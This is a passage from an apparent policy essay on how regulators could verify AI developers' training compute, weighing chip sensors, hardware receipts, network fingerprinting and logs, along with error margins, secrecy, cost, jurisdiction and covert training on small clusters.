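- **Sensors outside the chips.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how analog sensors could count the hours in which chips are active. Inspectors would also re-run some of the declared jobs to check that they match their descriptions.
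- **Receipts from the hardware.** In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the hardware issues a receipt for each job. An operator could combine the receipts to prove that its chips were busy with permitted work, without disclosing what the work was.
- **The network connection.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't need a device on every chip or server.

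Logs are the easiest to introduce because developers already need something similar to manage their own clusters. Dean and Larsen designed their scheme for a different purpose, to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. They acknowledge that the basic version isn't robust enough, since a company could use chips outside the scheme or mislabel its research. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

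The example cluster has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so a 6% error is about 2.6 million chip-hours, enough for 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would easily catch the false declaration, which leaves out almost 18 million chip-hours. But if a company declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations and had really used 1.2 × 10²⁵, the difference would be smaller than the error. Compute accounting with this error can therefore expose large understatements, but a regulator should use other evidence, such as capability tests, for models near the threshold.

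Anthropic has moved some way towards disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported how the company allocates its compute and described a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Both the disclosure and the plan are voluntary, though, as was the compute check that Anthropic dropped during METR's review.

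### Secrecy, cost and jurisdiction

Developers have good reason to object to handing over detailed logs, because a list of a company's experiments, with the code and data for each, would reveal its research strategy. Even the total computing power used is sensitive. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively, but considered the issue too important to keep them secret.

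An inspector can test the declared figure of 9 × 10²⁴ operations knowing only how many chips ran and on which dates. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that a compute provider could confirm usage without disclosing proprietary details. The inspector would need the code and data only if the usage didn't match the declared figure, and could read them on the company's premises.

Cost is a weaker objection to checking records than to installing new hardware. Training compute rises with spending, so a threshold mostly spares small developers, and a €500,000 review would add about 1% to the cost of the €48 million training run in the example. Sensors or special chips in every large data centre would cost far more and would need years of testing against people trying to fool them. The regulator also needs staff who understand clusters. The Joint Research Centre, ECAT's parent body, turned to outside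 specialists for its study of the AI Act's threshold, another work titled *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three, because EU inspectors would need permission to visit an American or Chinese data centre. Sensors or network recorders could send evidence to Brussels from abroad, but somebody would still have to install them and check them for tampering. It would be more practical for regulators in the host country to collect the evidence and share it. This would require an agreement with the governments that have the most to lose if their companies are slowed down.

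Some developers might also train in secret. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for any international agreement that depends on watching large clusters, because smaller, unwatched ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and estimates that a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest improvements. The 20,000 chips in the example would need about 145 days to perform that many operations, and a site drawing 28 megawatts for five months is difficult to hide, although every improvement in algorithms makes the necessary site smaller.
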